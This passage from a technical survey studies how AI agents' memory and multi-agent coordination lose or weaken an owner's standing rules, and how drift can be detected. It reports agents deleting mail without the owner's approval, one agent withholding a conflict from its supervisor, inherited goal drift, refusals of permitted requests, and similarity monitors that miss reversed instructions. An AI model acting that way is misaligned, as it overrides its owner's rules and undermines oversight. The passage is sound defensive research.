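The table suggests a trade-off between tracking changes and keeping constant facts. The consolidating memory seldom gave outdated values but had lost nearly all the facts that never changed. MemoryOS kept every fact but usually gave an outdated value when something had changed. An attribute that changes often is mentioned often, so a summary always has a recent mention to draw on, whereas a fact stated once is lost if any rewrite omits it. A store that keeps all the old values can return one of them instead of the current value.

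An owner's standing rule is usually a constant, stated once, so the memory that adapts best to a user's changing life may be the worst place to keep it. The comparison makes the consolidating memory look somewhat better than it is, because an attribute it has lost doesn't count as outdated. With self-managed notes, a strong model can also do well at both adapting to changes and retaining constants.

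In one run, the agent's running summary lost a fact that had stayed true. Early on, a user mentioned being loyal to a cosmetics brand, and gpt-6-luna recorded this in the summary. The line was 40 percent of the way through the summary at session 8 and 93 percent by session 30. The summaries then exceeded their word limit, so the harness cut words from the end, and by session 35 the line was gone. The model had kept the line for more than 20 sessions, and the cut would not have removed it if it had stayed near the top. The loss seems to have come from the model's summarizing and the harness's cutting together, though this is a single case.

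At session 30, the maintenance test replaced the model that wrote the memory but kept the same model for answering questions. When gpt-4o-mini took over notes that gpt-6-luna had managed, an additional 18 percent of the stored facts disappeared. When gpt-6-luna took over from gpt-4o-mini, the loss was 21 percentage points lower than without the change. Switching to a newer model can also increase the loss. When Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5 in the consolidating memory, an additional 64 percent of the stored facts disappeared. Memories that stored raw conversation, and most that stored extracted notes, hardly changed.

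In most of the rewriting memories, losses moved toward the level that the new model reaches on its own. This suggests that the effect comes mainly from how the new model writes rather than from a mismatch with the old model's notes. Results also varied widely between histories. For the running summary on gpt-6-luna, the loss averaged 24 percent, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points.

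### What a stronger model can repair

A stronger model improves only the work it does itself. The table gives AgingBench's accuracy on constant facts at session 50.

| What the model can use | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation in the context window | 8% | 94% |
| Notes the model manages itself | 19% | 87% |
| Searchable raw conversation | 58% | 62% |
| Latest session plus a consolidated summary | 7% | 2% |

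The stronger model did far better when it had the full conversation or its own notes. It gained only 4 points when it had to search the conversation, because the search index often failed to return the right passage. The consolidating memory had usually lost the facts before either model answered. Replacing the email assistant's model might therefore change very little if the fault is in its retriever.

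Even these scores may be too high, because most questions named the fact they were about. Accuracy fell when Zhu and colleagues instead asked agents to carry out a task that depended on the fact, such as writing to "my current nutritionist". Most of the wrong replies still looked complete, and the agents asked the user for the missing information in only a minority of them. A request to clear out old mail gives a retriever even fewer clues for finding a rule about permission.

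### How much of this is interaction?

AgingBench mostly compares complete memory systems, so many of its results can't separate an interaction from two independent defects. But the table above contains one useful comparison, between reading the full conversation and searching it. Treat gpt-6-luna with the full conversation as the baseline, which has an error rate of 6 percent. The weaker model alone raises this to 92 percent, and the retriever alone to 38 percent. Together they produce 42 percent, so

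I = 0.42 − 0.92 − 0.38 + 0.06 = −0.82

Part of this is a ceiling effect, because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent. But accuracy was 58 percent, and it would have been about 5 percent if the two defects had been independent. The full conversation was too long for the weaker model to use well, and the imperfect retriever shortened the model's input.

A separate AgingBench experiment found a harmful interaction, using gpt-6-luna and histories of 200 sessions. When an attribute had 6 successive values, the model gave the current one 97 percent of the time with search and 94 percent with the full conversation. With 30 values, accuracy fell to 32 percent with search and 83 percent with the full conversation. If we treat the extra values as one imperfection and the search as the other, I is 0.54. The extra values come from changes in the user's life rather than from a component. But a store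 that removed old values would have held few of them, so the loss does depend on the combination of writing and retrieval.

*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) combined three ways of writing long conversations to memory with three ways of retrieving from it, and tested GPT-5-mini on 1,540 questions. The table gives the accuracy of each combination.

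| What the memory stores | Search by meaning | Search by keywords | Both, with a model choosing the best results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw conversation | 77.9% | 59.2% | 81.1% |
| Extracted facts | 72.2% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Session summaries | 70.1% | 62.7% | 73.3% |

Most of the variation in accuracy comes from the search method. Averaged across storage methods, accuracy ranged from 57.1 to 77.2 percent depending on the search method. The paper reports that the storage method changed accuracy by only 3 to 8 points within each search method, but its table shows 8 to 13 points.

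We can calculate I from error rates, using raw conversation and search by meaning as the baseline. Summaries alone added 7.8 points of error and keyword search alone added 18.7, but the two together added 15.2, so I is about −11 points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is because summaries put more useful keywords into each entry. Extracted facts and keyword search together added about 4 points more than the sum of their separate effects. With the combined search, I was 0 for summaries and −2 points for extracted facts. In this experiment, most of the harm was additive, and the largest interaction reduced error.

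The model that reads the memory also affects which memory system works best. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026) tested agents that answer questions about digital models of buildings. It kept the stored memories the same for 143 tasks and changed only the reading model. File-based memory scored highest with Gemini 3.5 Flash, while Mem0, which stores extracted facts, scored highest with Grok.

These experiments concern facts. The best evidence about rules comes from Chen, who tested combinations of summarizers and acting models. Using DeepSeek instead of GLM as the summarizer raised violations by 26 points when Claude acted and by 80 when DeepSeek acted. The difference between these increases gives an I of 0.54, although it is the largest contrast in a table with only 15 episodes per cell. For this failure to occur, the summary has to lose the rule and the acting model has to go ahead without it, so each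 weakness increases the effect of the other. Zhang, Liu and colleagues selected pairs of harness updates that were safe separately but unsafe together, so those pairs are also interactions by definition.

The retriever's failures do not determine what a pruner deletes in any of these factorial comparisons. Yuan and colleagues, for example, built each memory before asking any questions, so a failed search could not affect the next search. The 0.38 in the worked case therefore follows from its assumptions, and none of these experiments tested whether a real retriever and pruner would produce a similar value.

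## What changes when several agents share the same state?

When several agents share the same state, one agent can change it after another has read it but before the other has acted. The group may then break a rule even though each agent followed it based on what it saw. Database researchers described this problem in 1995, and several papers from 2026 reproduce it with AI agents or their memory stores. Studies of agent teams show that coordination often fails, but most of these failures don't change the agents' rules or goals. There is much less evidence that agents change one another's values.

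### Three arrangements and what each adds

Suppose the owner of the email assistant replaces it with a team of agents. In one common arrangement, a coordinator divides the work among workers and collects the results. The owner tells the coordinator to clean up the inbox and to ask before deleting anything, and the coordinator tells a worker to "clear out the newsletters". This handoff error resembles a bad summary, because the coordinator shortened the request to what the worker needed for the task and left out the rule about asking first. The worker could not have forgotten the rule, since it was never in the worker's context window.

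Developers report similar losses. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which agents kept using the placeholder "example.com" instead of the web domain they had been given. In another, a team's shared context disappeared whenever the next agent took over.

Giving each agent a private context prevents some failures and worsens others. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), these agents cannot lose a shared conversation history because they have none. But the paper lists "scope distortion" during delegation as a more severe form of an agent disobeying its task specification.

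Agents can also work in sequence, with each one starting from the previous one's output. The last agent may then receive the owner's words only after several rewrites, and it may rely too heavily on what it receives. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequence of agents that estimated a probability for a prediction market. The later agents gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

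In the third arrangement, the agents read from and write to the same store. No agent has to pass the rule on, but the agents can overwrite each other's work. For example, suppose two agents open the team's rules file at the same time. One adds "never delete mail from the accountant", the other adds "archive receipts monthly", and each saves the whole file. The later save erases the rule added in the earlier one. Database researchers call this a lost update.

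Agents that share state can easily overwrite one another's changes, a problem known as a lost update. In *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to the same entry in a store that keeps only the latest version, and they silently overwrote one another in all 20 trials. The paper notes that memory systems such as Letta, Mem0 and LangMem assume that each item has only one writer. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance.

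### Acting on an old goal

An agent can also act on a goal that has changed since the agent read it. In a made-up example from Khan, an agent that books flights reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting the reservation. Meanwhile, the user tells another agent to move the trip to 21 June. The first agent then books the flight for the wrong date, 14 June, even though no part of the system has malfunctioned.

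Agents are especially exposed to this because they take so long to write. Suppose other agents change a record once every ten minutes on average, at random times. The chance that it changes between an agent's reading and its action is

P = 1 − exp(−t/T)

where t is the time between reading and acting, and T is ten minutes. A database operation that takes 10 milliseconds has a chance of about 1 in 60,000. An agent that takes 30 seconds has a chance of about 5 percent.

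A correction can arrive too late in the same way. *Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (2026) describes an agent that reads a plan and keeps following it after a second agent corrects it. Khan tested three model families in a related case, where a supervising agent could withdraw a plan that other work already depended on. The supervisors withdrew it in 0, 15.5 and 44.5 percent of sessions, depending on the model family. In all 120 sessions where the supervisor withdrew the plan, the ordinary system still produced a corrupted result. A version that tracked which work depended on which plan prevented all 120 corrupted results.

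An agent that follows an outdated goal still has the same priorities, because it would follow the new goal after reading it. This is a coordination failure unless the old goal overwrites the new one in the shared store.

### Two agents and two backups

*A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) defined a subtler problem called write skew, which can occur even when no agent overwrites another's changes or changes its goal. Suppose two agents must free disk space under the rule "never delete the last backup", and there are two backups, from Monday and Tuesday.

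| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Backups left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sees both backups | | Monday, Tuesday |
| 2 | | Sees both backups | Monday, Tuesday |
| 3 | | Deletes Monday's, since Tuesday's exists | Tuesday |
| 4 | Deletes Tuesday's, since Monday's existed at step 1 | | None |

Both agents checked the rule, and each deletion complied with it, given what that agent had seen. If either agent had finished before the other started, the second would have found a single backup and kept it.

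In the notation that Berenson and colleagues use, the sequence is

r1[x] r1[y] r2[x] r2[y] w2[x] c2 w1[y] c1

Here r means read, w means write and c means commit (make the change final). The numbers identify the agents, x is Monday's backup and y is Tuesday's. The paper's own example is a bank that lets one of a customer's accounts go negative as long as the total does not. Two accounts hold 50 each. Two withdrawals of 90, one from each account, pass the check because each alone would leave a total of 10, but together they leave a total of −80.

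Snapshot isolation, a common safeguard, does not catch this. Each transaction (a group of reads and writes that belong together) works from a fixed picture of the data as it was when the transaction began, and the database rejects a transaction if another one has meanwhile changed the same item. This prevents lost updates, but the two agents changed different items, so the database accepts both deletions. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012) gives a similar example of two doctors on call who each sign off because the other is still listed. The paper adds that locking the records being changed would not help, because each doctor changes a different record.

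The stricter guarantee, serializability, requires the result to match that of running the transactions one at a time in some order. No such order leaves zero backups, so the database has to reject one of the deletions.

Losing both backups is harmful, but it isn't value drift, because the rule is still there and both agents would still apply it. Write skew can cause drift if the deleted items are copies of a rule. Suppose "ask before deleting anything" is stored in both the team's notes and its task list, and two pruners built to remove duplicates run at the same time. Each finds both copies and deletes one, but they choose different copies, so neither copy of the rule remains.

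### Which rules hold without coordination

Making agents wait for one another is slow, so it helps to know which rules require it. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, answer this with a property called invariant confluence. An invariant is a rule that the data must always satisfy, such as "at least one backup exists". Let two copies of the data start from the same valid state and change separately, with each copy obeying the invariant I at every step. The operations are invariant confluent if merging the two results always gives a valid state:

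if I(D₁) and I(D₂), then I(D₁ ⊔ D₂)

D₁ and D₂ are the two results and ⊔ is the merge. The backup rule fails this test. One agent's copy contains only Tuesday's backup and the other's contains only Monday's. Both copies are valid, but merging the two deletions leaves no backups. Bailis and colleagues use almost the same example, in which two transactions remove different users from a database that must always have at least one user.

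"Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems" proves that a system can keep an invariant without coordination if and only if its operations are invariant confluent, meaning that separately updated copies that each satisfy the invariant still satisfy it when merged. The "only if" part assumes that the system always responds and that its copies eventually agree. Better software or a more careful agent cannot get around this limit, because the agent needs information from a copy it cannot see.

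The table applies their results to rules that an agent team might have.

| Rule | Holds without coordination? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never email anyone outside the company | Yes | If neither agent sends such an email, the merged record contains none |
| No single purchase above $100 | Yes | Each purchase can be checked alone |
| No more than $100 spent in total | No | Two purchases of $60 each pass separately |
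| Keep at least one backup | No | Two deletions each pass separately |
| Give every case a unique number | Yes, if each agent has its own range of numbers | Otherwise two agents can pick the same one |
| Every deletion needs the owner's approval | Yes, unless the owner can withdraw an approval | One agent may delete while another records the withdrawal |

The email assistant's rule is therefore fairly safe in a team as long as every agent has it and approvals are final. Rules about totals and minimums are easier to break. Designers can sometimes replace such a rule with a stricter one that each agent can check alone, for example by splitting a $100 budget into $50 for each of two agents. But this split blocks an agent that needs $60 even when the other needs nothing.

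The analysis covers only rules that somebody has stated precisely. Bailis and colleagues warn that a database may still violate an application's real requirements if the stated invariants are wrong or incomplete. "Ask before deleting anything important" would be hard to write as an invariant, because a database can't check whether something is important.

### Database safeguards for agents

In March 2026, *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* stated that nobody had formally defined consistency for memory shared by several agents. Three months later, Khan proposed a definition with computer-checked proofs. It adapts database guarantees to operations in which an agent reads, spends a long time generating text, and then writes.

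Khan measured how often GPT-4o agents acted on outdated data in three kinds of task. The rates were 1, 35 and 100 percent. Khan designed the tasks with the lowest and highest rates to produce extreme results, so the results show how much the rate depends on the task but are weak evidence about ordinary use.

To prevent conflicts, one serializable method lets agents proceed and rejects outdated work at the end. It used about 8 percent more tokens in one task and had no measurable overhead in the others. Locking records while an agent worked raised token use to as much as 1.6 times the original with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither method can recall an email that an agent has already sent.

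*TOKI* (2026) tested write skew in a memory store for agents. Two writers each read the same two competing, equally weighted memories, and each promoted a different one. The PostgreSQL database allowed both changes in every run at its two weaker isolation settings, one of which is snapshot isolation. Only the serializable setting prevented this, by rejecting one of the two changes each time. If the competing memories were "ask before deleting" and "delete without asking", the weaker settings could leave both in force.

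Not every database offers the strictest setting. Amazon's *Aurora DSQL* (2026) provides only snapshot isolation, and its developers show customers how to work around write skew. One method is to design the data so that any changes that could jointly break a rule must also update the same record. In the backup example, every deletion could be required to update a shared count of backups. The database would then detect that both agents had changed the count and reject one agent's deletion.

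Giving each record a single writer prevents lost updates, but an agent can still read a value that another agent is about to change. In a case from *CoAgent* (2026), one agent repairs a live service that runs a faulty version of its software. A second agent sets up a trial copy that should match the live service, but reads the version number before the repair is finished, so the copy still runs the faulty version after the live service is fixed. This happens even though the agents never write to the same place and each does its task faithfully.

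*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a framework and proves that it is free of write skew, whatever order the agents' proposals arrive in. Like the theorem about confluence, this result covers only the rules that people have written into the system.

### What goes wrong in agent teams

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), is the largest study of failures in agent teams. Its dataset contains 1,642 traces, or full records of runs, from seven systems that write software, solve mathematics problems or carry out general tasks. Experts read about 150 traces and developed a list of 14 kinds of failure. They agreed closely when they labelled traces independently (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect). The researchers then checked a language model, OpenAI's o1, against the human labels and used it to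 label the rest.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps, not knowing when to stop, disobeying the task specification |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning, drifting off the task, not asking for clarification |
| Checking the result | 24% | Wrong checks, missing or incomplete checks, stopping too early |

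In one trace, a supervisor told another agent to log in to a phone app with an email address. The agent read in the documentation that the app required a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor and tried the email address anyway.

These shares don't show how much failure comes from using several agents, because a single agent can also repeat steps or stop too early. Even the most common failure in the "misalignment between agents" category, acting against one's own reasoning, can happen with only one agent. The list also omits lost updates and write skew. Khan attributes this to benchmarks that rarely make agents compete for the same data, so the omission is only weak evidence that such failures are rare.

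Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair two of the systems. In ChatDev, where agents play the staff of a software company, better prompts allowed only the senior agent in a conversation to end it. A structural change let the agents repeat the work until the one playing the chief technology officer had confirmed that all the reviews were satisfied. In AG2, which solved mathematics problems, the new prompt included an instruction to check the answer, and the new structure gave the checking to a separate agent. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

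| System and test | Original | Better prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, small programs | 25.0 | 34.4 | 40.6 |
| ChatDev, HumanEval (short functions) | 89.6 | 90.3 | 91.5 |
| AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics | 84.8 | 89.8 | 85.5 |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics | 84.3 | 89.0 | 88.8 |

The largest gain was 15.6 percentage points, and ChatDev still failed on most of the small programs. Changing the structure helped more than changing the prompts in ChatDev but less in AG2, so neither repair is best in general. The models were also older, and newer ones may need these repairs less.

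Rehman and colleagues collected 22,848 closed issues that developers had reported in 21 open-source projects, and kept the 944 that concerned several agents working together.

| Category | Share of issues | Most common types (number of issues) |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and execution | 22.0% | Coordination and handoff (62), order of execution (40) |
| Memory and state | 14.7% | Lost context (42), inconsistent state (36) |
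| Integration | 6.7% | Connections to outside services (36), wrong parameters (8) |
| Communication | 2.6% | Message format (12), network connection (6) |

Lost context, inconsistent state and problems with handoffs account for 140 issues, or 15 percent. One developer reported that when agents ran in parallel, the final state was missing some of their contributions, a visible symptom of a lost update. Most of the integration problems concerned outside services rather than the agents' effects on each other.

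These are shares of complaints, not failure rates, and 13.2 percent of the issues were feature requests. The sample also leaves out open issues. In *What Challenges Do Developers Face in AI Agent Systems?*, Asgari, Panichella and colleagues (2025) studied 64,098 issues and found that orchestration and retrieval problems attract less attention but are harder to resolve, so a sample of closed issues may contain too few of them. Silent failures, such as a rule that vanishes without an error message, may never be reported as issues.

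### Do errors and values spread between agents?

When agents share a memory store, an error in one agent's notes can affect every agent that reads them, not just the one that wrote them. If one agent's reflector stores "newsletters need no confirmation", the whole team may stop asking for confirmation. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists "provenance collapse" among the failures of such stores, meaning that the record of where a memory came from is lost. Other agents then cannot tell one agent's guess from the owner's instruction.

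Errors do not always grow as they spread. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, studied six team workflows with three Qwen models and distinguished agents that amplify an incoming error from those that weaken or correct it. By measuring how each agent responds to errors, they could predict fairly well which conditions would harm the final answer (rank correlation 0.84, versus 0.47 for a simpler method). *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that tracking risk over several steps only slightly improved predictions in sequential teams. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, report that the outcome depends on which agents communicate with each other, and that a consensus is hard to reverse once formed.

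These results concern wrong answers. For values, *Inherited Goal Drift* provides the closest comparison with a single agent, using a simulated stock-trading task. Recent models mostly kept to their assigned goal when they worked from their own history. Many drifted when they continued from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. An agent that takes over another's work may therefore also adopt its priorities.

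The experiments by Geng and colleagues suggest the same thing. GPT-5 changed its stated position far more often after debating another model than after doing its own research. The topics and the amount of text also differed between the two conditions, so the other model's presence may explain only part of the gap. Neither study had agents share a memory for weeks, which would give a norm more time to spread.

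Agents can also correct one another. ChatDev got its best results when its agents repeated their reviews, and a separate checker helped AG2 when it ran on GPT-4o. But checkers can miss problems they don't check for. ChatDev's reviewers once approved a chess program that didn't follow the rules of chess, after superficial checks such as whether the code compiled. Similarly, a reviewer of the email team's work might confirm that the inbox is tidy without checking whether the owner approved the deletions.

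*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes another prediction-market case, in which one agent held a correct minority view but gave it up after the others criticized it. Similarly, if only one agent in a team still remembers the owner's rule, the others could argue it out of following the rule.

### Failed coordination or changed values?

An investigator can distinguish a timing failure from value drift by giving each agent the current state and the rules now in the store, then repeating the request. The agents with the backups would pass this test because each would see that only one backup was left and keep it, so their failure came from timing. The failure is value drift if the store no longer contains the rule, or contains a weaker version that nobody authorized, because the agents will then break the original rule however well they coordinate.

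A timing error between agents can cause a lasting change. This happens when a lost update, in which one agent's write overwrites another's, erases a rule. It can also happen when a reflector sees that the team deleted both backups without complaint and concludes that backups are unimportant.

The worker that never received the rule "ask before deleting anything" is harder to classify. Its own rules have not changed, but the owner's previous assistant asked before deleting and the new team does not. The owner authorized the move to a team but not the loss of the rule, so the team as a whole has drifted even though no agent in it has.

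## How can drift be detected and traced to its source?

Developers can detect drift by giving an agent the same requests before and after its memory changes and comparing its behaviour. To find the source, they can replace one stage of the memory at a time with a perfect substitute, or switch components on and off until the behaviour changes. Scores that measure how much a text or an agent's general behaviour has changed take less work, but they can miss a reversed rule completely. Every method also requires a record of what the owner has authorized, because wanted and unwanted changes can look identical.

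### Why ordinary monitoring misses it

All of the email assistant's components can pass their tests while the assistant loses its rule to "ask before deleting anything". A developer might check that the summarizer writes short texts that let work continue, that the pruner keeps the store small, and that the retriever finds notes about the conference when the owner mentions it. None of these tests checks whether the rule is still there after the components have run.

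Reading the assistant's replies does little to help detect drift, because a reply like "I've cleared out the conference emails" looks the same whether or not the owner approved the deletions. In the AgingBench tests by Zhu and colleagues, gpt-4o-mini answered questions by searching a growing store of raw conversation. As similar facts accumulated, it increasingly answered with another person's details, and it rarely declined to answer. The pattern may be weaker in ordinary conversation, because the test prompt discouraged declining by calling for only a name or number.

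### Replacing one stage at a time

AgingBench also includes a way to trace wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues put the same questions to an agent under three conditions and measure its accuracy in each:

- P1 is the accuracy of the agent as it normally runs.
- P2 is its accuracy with perfect retrieval. Whatever the model searches for, it receives the stored entries that bear on the question.
- P3 is its accuracy with the original evidence. The model receives the passages in which the user stated the facts, so neither writing nor retrieval can have damaged them.

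Under P2 and P3 the model also receives competing entries, such as an older value, with no sign of which one is right. The differences between the conditions give three errors:

use error = 1 − P3

write error = P3 − P2

read error = P2 − P1

Suppose P1 is 0.55, P2 is 0.80 and P3 is 0.95. Out of 100 questions, the agent gets 45 wrong. Perfect retrieval corrects 25 of them, so the read error is 0.25. Supplying the original evidence corrects another 15, so the write error is 0.15. The model still gets 5 wrong even with that evidence, so the use error is 0.05. A team with time for one repair should probably start with the retriever. A stronger model would correct few of these answers unless it also searched better.

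Memory systems that give the same wrong answer can need different repairs. In one AgingBench case, six systems failed in the same way on a question about the user's finance app and the bank connected to it. Three needed better retrieval, and the other three needed better writing to memory. One running summary had dropped the right bank and recorded details of another person's app as the user's own interest.

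Zhu and colleagues treat the result as pointing to a "candidate stage" rather than proving the cause, partly because the stages affect each other. Suppose the summarizer rewords the deletion rule so oddly that the retriever cannot find it. Perfect retrieval would still return the reworded rule, so the method would count a read error, even though better writing would also have prevented the failure.

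The use error is also too low, because P3 supplies clean evidence. When the researchers mixed the same evidence into the text that the model normally saw, use errors had grown by session 50 in systems that extract or rewrite memories. A substitution can also lower accuracy, which would make one of the errors negative. The researchers report such cases as anomalies. The method can be checked on a store of raw conversation, where the write error should be zero because nothing has been rewritten.

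A developer can adapt the method to rules by measuring how often the assistant keeps the rule instead of how often it answers correctly. For P2, the developer puts whatever version of the rule remains in the store into the context window. For P3, the developer puts in the owner's original sentence. *Governance Decay* ran a test close to P3. It added the missing rule back to a summary, and GLM-5.1 stopped breaking the rule. If the assistant still deletes mail without asking when the owner's sentence is in the context window, the model is failing to follow an intact rule, which is not drift.

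### Repeating the same requests

Substitution helps once a developer suspects a problem. To notice one, the developer can repeat a fixed set of requests around each compaction, consolidation or model change. *Governance Decay* measures the effect of compaction as

Δ = V(after) − V(before)

V is the share of trials in which the agent breaks the rule when given the same request. Each trial should use simulated tools and a copy of the memory, so that the test doesn't delete real mail or alter the original memory.

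The set needs permitted requests as well as forbidden ones, since an assistant that refused everything would never break a rule. Even with the rules in full view, the agents in *Governance Decay* refused 10 percent of permitted requests, such as emailing someone inside the company. A mixed set can also help to distinguish the forms of drift:

| Request to the email assistant | Expected response | What a different response suggests |
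|---|---|---|
| Clear out last year's conference | Propose deletions and wait | A lost or weakened rule |
| Clear out old newsletters | Propose deletions and wait | An invented exception, if only this response changes |
| File this receipt | File it without asking | A rule that has become stronger |
| Find my tax documents | Search as thoroughly as before | A preference applied where it does not belong |

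A low violation rate does not prove that the rule survived. The models in *Governance Decay* took the forbidden action in only 47 percent of episodes when they had no rule, so a developer should also run the requests with the rule removed. To isolate the effect of replacing a model, Zhu and colleagues run the same history twice, with and without the replacement, because a memory may lose facts either way.

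Small tests can miss a real change. If a compaction makes the assistant break its rule in 10 percent of trials, 20 trials have a 12 percent chance of showing no violation. It takes 29 trials to bring that chance below 5 percent. Testing four requests this way takes more than a hundred trials for every nightly consolidation, so a developer might run a few each night and the full set before a release.

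Test requests should be tasks rather than direct questions, because AgingBench's agents did worse on tasks. Indirect requests gave agents with searchable memories less to search for. Agents with the whole memory in the prompt often still had the fact they needed but overlooked it while working.

The gap could be larger for a standing rule. "What is your rule about deletions?" is almost a search query for the rule, so the retriever may find the rule when asked this question but miss it during a real clean-up. Asking also puts the rule back into the conversation, which can spoil later trials.

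### Turning components on and off

A before-and-after test can show that the assistant changed around a compaction, but not whether other components contributed. To find out, a developer can run the same history with different components switched off. Without the summarizer, the harness keeps the full history. Without the pruner it deletes nothing, without the reflector it stores no lessons, and without the retriever it gives the model the whole store, which must fit in the context window.

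Four components that can be on or off form 16 combinations. Five runs are enough to cover every pair:

| Run | Summarizer | Pruner | Reflector | Retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off | On |
| 5 | On | On | On | Off |

For any two components, the table contains a run with both on, a run with both off, and runs with each one on and the other off. Engineers call this a covering array. The number of runs saved grows quickly with the size of the system. A device with 20 inputs that each take 10 values has 10²⁰ combinations, but one tool can cover every pair of values in 180 tests, according to *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004).

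Studies suggest that software failures usually take only a few conditions to trigger. Among 109 medical device recalls, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97 percent of the flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In an early web browser and an early web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 percent of failures, and none needed more than six. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from NIST, the US standards institute that ran several of these studies, therefore warns that testing pairs is not enough and recommends covering combinations of four to six factors.

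For our four components, that means all 16 combinations. The five runs leave out the combination with every component switched on, which is how the assistant normally works. They also never run a component alone, so they cannot be used to calculate the interaction term I. If run 3 fails, the developer does not know which of its three active components contributed. Pairwise testing can also miss failures that need three parts. For example, Zhang, Liu and colleagues found 18 sets of three harness updates that were unsafe only when all three were combined.

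The medical figures may also be too optimistic for agents. Only 109 of the 342 recalls contained enough information to count the conditions, and all of them concerned defects that someone had noticed. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the approach may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and an agent's memory depends heavily on them. In the worked example of a retriever and a pruner, the interaction was zero after three sessions and large after a hundred, so even testing all 16 combinations would miss it if each run were short.

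### What telephone engineers tried

Telephone engineers had too many combinations to test, so they often began by filtering, which Calder and colleagues describe as a low-effort way to discard unlikely combinations before the more demanding analysis. Five memory components form ten pairs, and a developer could keep those in which one component influences what another does to a rule. The developer would keep the retriever and the pruner if pruning depends on how recently a search returned each note.

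A filter can discard the wrong pair, though. The bug that erased Claude Code's stored reasoning came from a step that Anthropic added to deal with expired prompt caches. A developer looking for threats to that reasoning might have ignored the prompt cache because it exists to save time and money.

Developers can find some interactions at design time. In *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, Au and Atlee (1997) wrote each telephone feature as a table of states and transitions, and their software searched the states that the features could reach in combination. It flagged cases such as one feature receiving data that another had altered. It detected 11 of the 23 known interactions in a benchmark. It missed some of the others because the notation could express only 15 of the 19 features involved.

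The ordinary code around a language model has states and transitions, even though nobody can write the model itself as such a table. A developer could check whether any sequence of steps sends the only copy of a rule through compaction. Flagging all altered data would be less useful, because most of what an agent's components read has already passed through another component.

Other methods worked while the network was running. Calder and colleagues describe a program that monitored the network's messages and treated it as an interaction whenever several features responded to the same event. Another method first recorded how each feature behaved alone, then used the recordings to detect interactions in the live network. A developer could do the same with the reflector by having it draw one lesson from the raw record and another from the summary. If only the lesson from the raw record includes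 the owner's rule, the summarizer has changed what the reflector learns.

This roughly doubles the reflector's work. Extra processing was also a drawback of the telephone methods, and Calder and colleagues found no conclusive study of those methods' use in industry.

### Can a single score detect drift?

It would be cheaper to compare the memory's text before and after a change. Some systems do this with embeddings, the lists of numbers that retrievers use to represent meaning. They calculate the cosine similarity of two lists a and b:

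cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Texts with the same embedding get a score of 1, and the distance is 1 minus the score. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm.

A crude embedding that only counts words shows how distance can be small when a rule is reversed and large when it is only reworded. "Do not delete mail without asking" has six words, and dropping "not" reverses the rule but keeps the other five. The cosine similarity is 5 / √(6 × 5), or 0.91, so the distance is only 0.09. "Always check with me before removing a message" means nearly the same as the original but shares no words with it, so its distance is 1.

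Real embeddings can make the same mistake, even though they capture more than shared words. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored them equally. Embeddings can also miss a reversal in longer texts. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two sentences of more than 40 words that differed only by the words "very well" and had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

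Embeddings contain some information about negation. Cao's larger comparison tested pairs of sentences that people had rated as nearly equivalent against pairs made up of a sentence and its negation. The models scored the nearly equivalent pair as more similar in 77 percent of cases, which is better than chance but far too unreliable for checking a rule about deletion.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a guard from a deployed system meant to raise an alarm when similarity fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 edits that changed an instruction's meaning, none of which scored below 0.83. One edit turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. Changing the threshold would hardly have helped, because even the best one did little better than chance. The score was worst at detecting changes in quantities and changes from "must" to "should",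 which are ways a standing rule might weaken.

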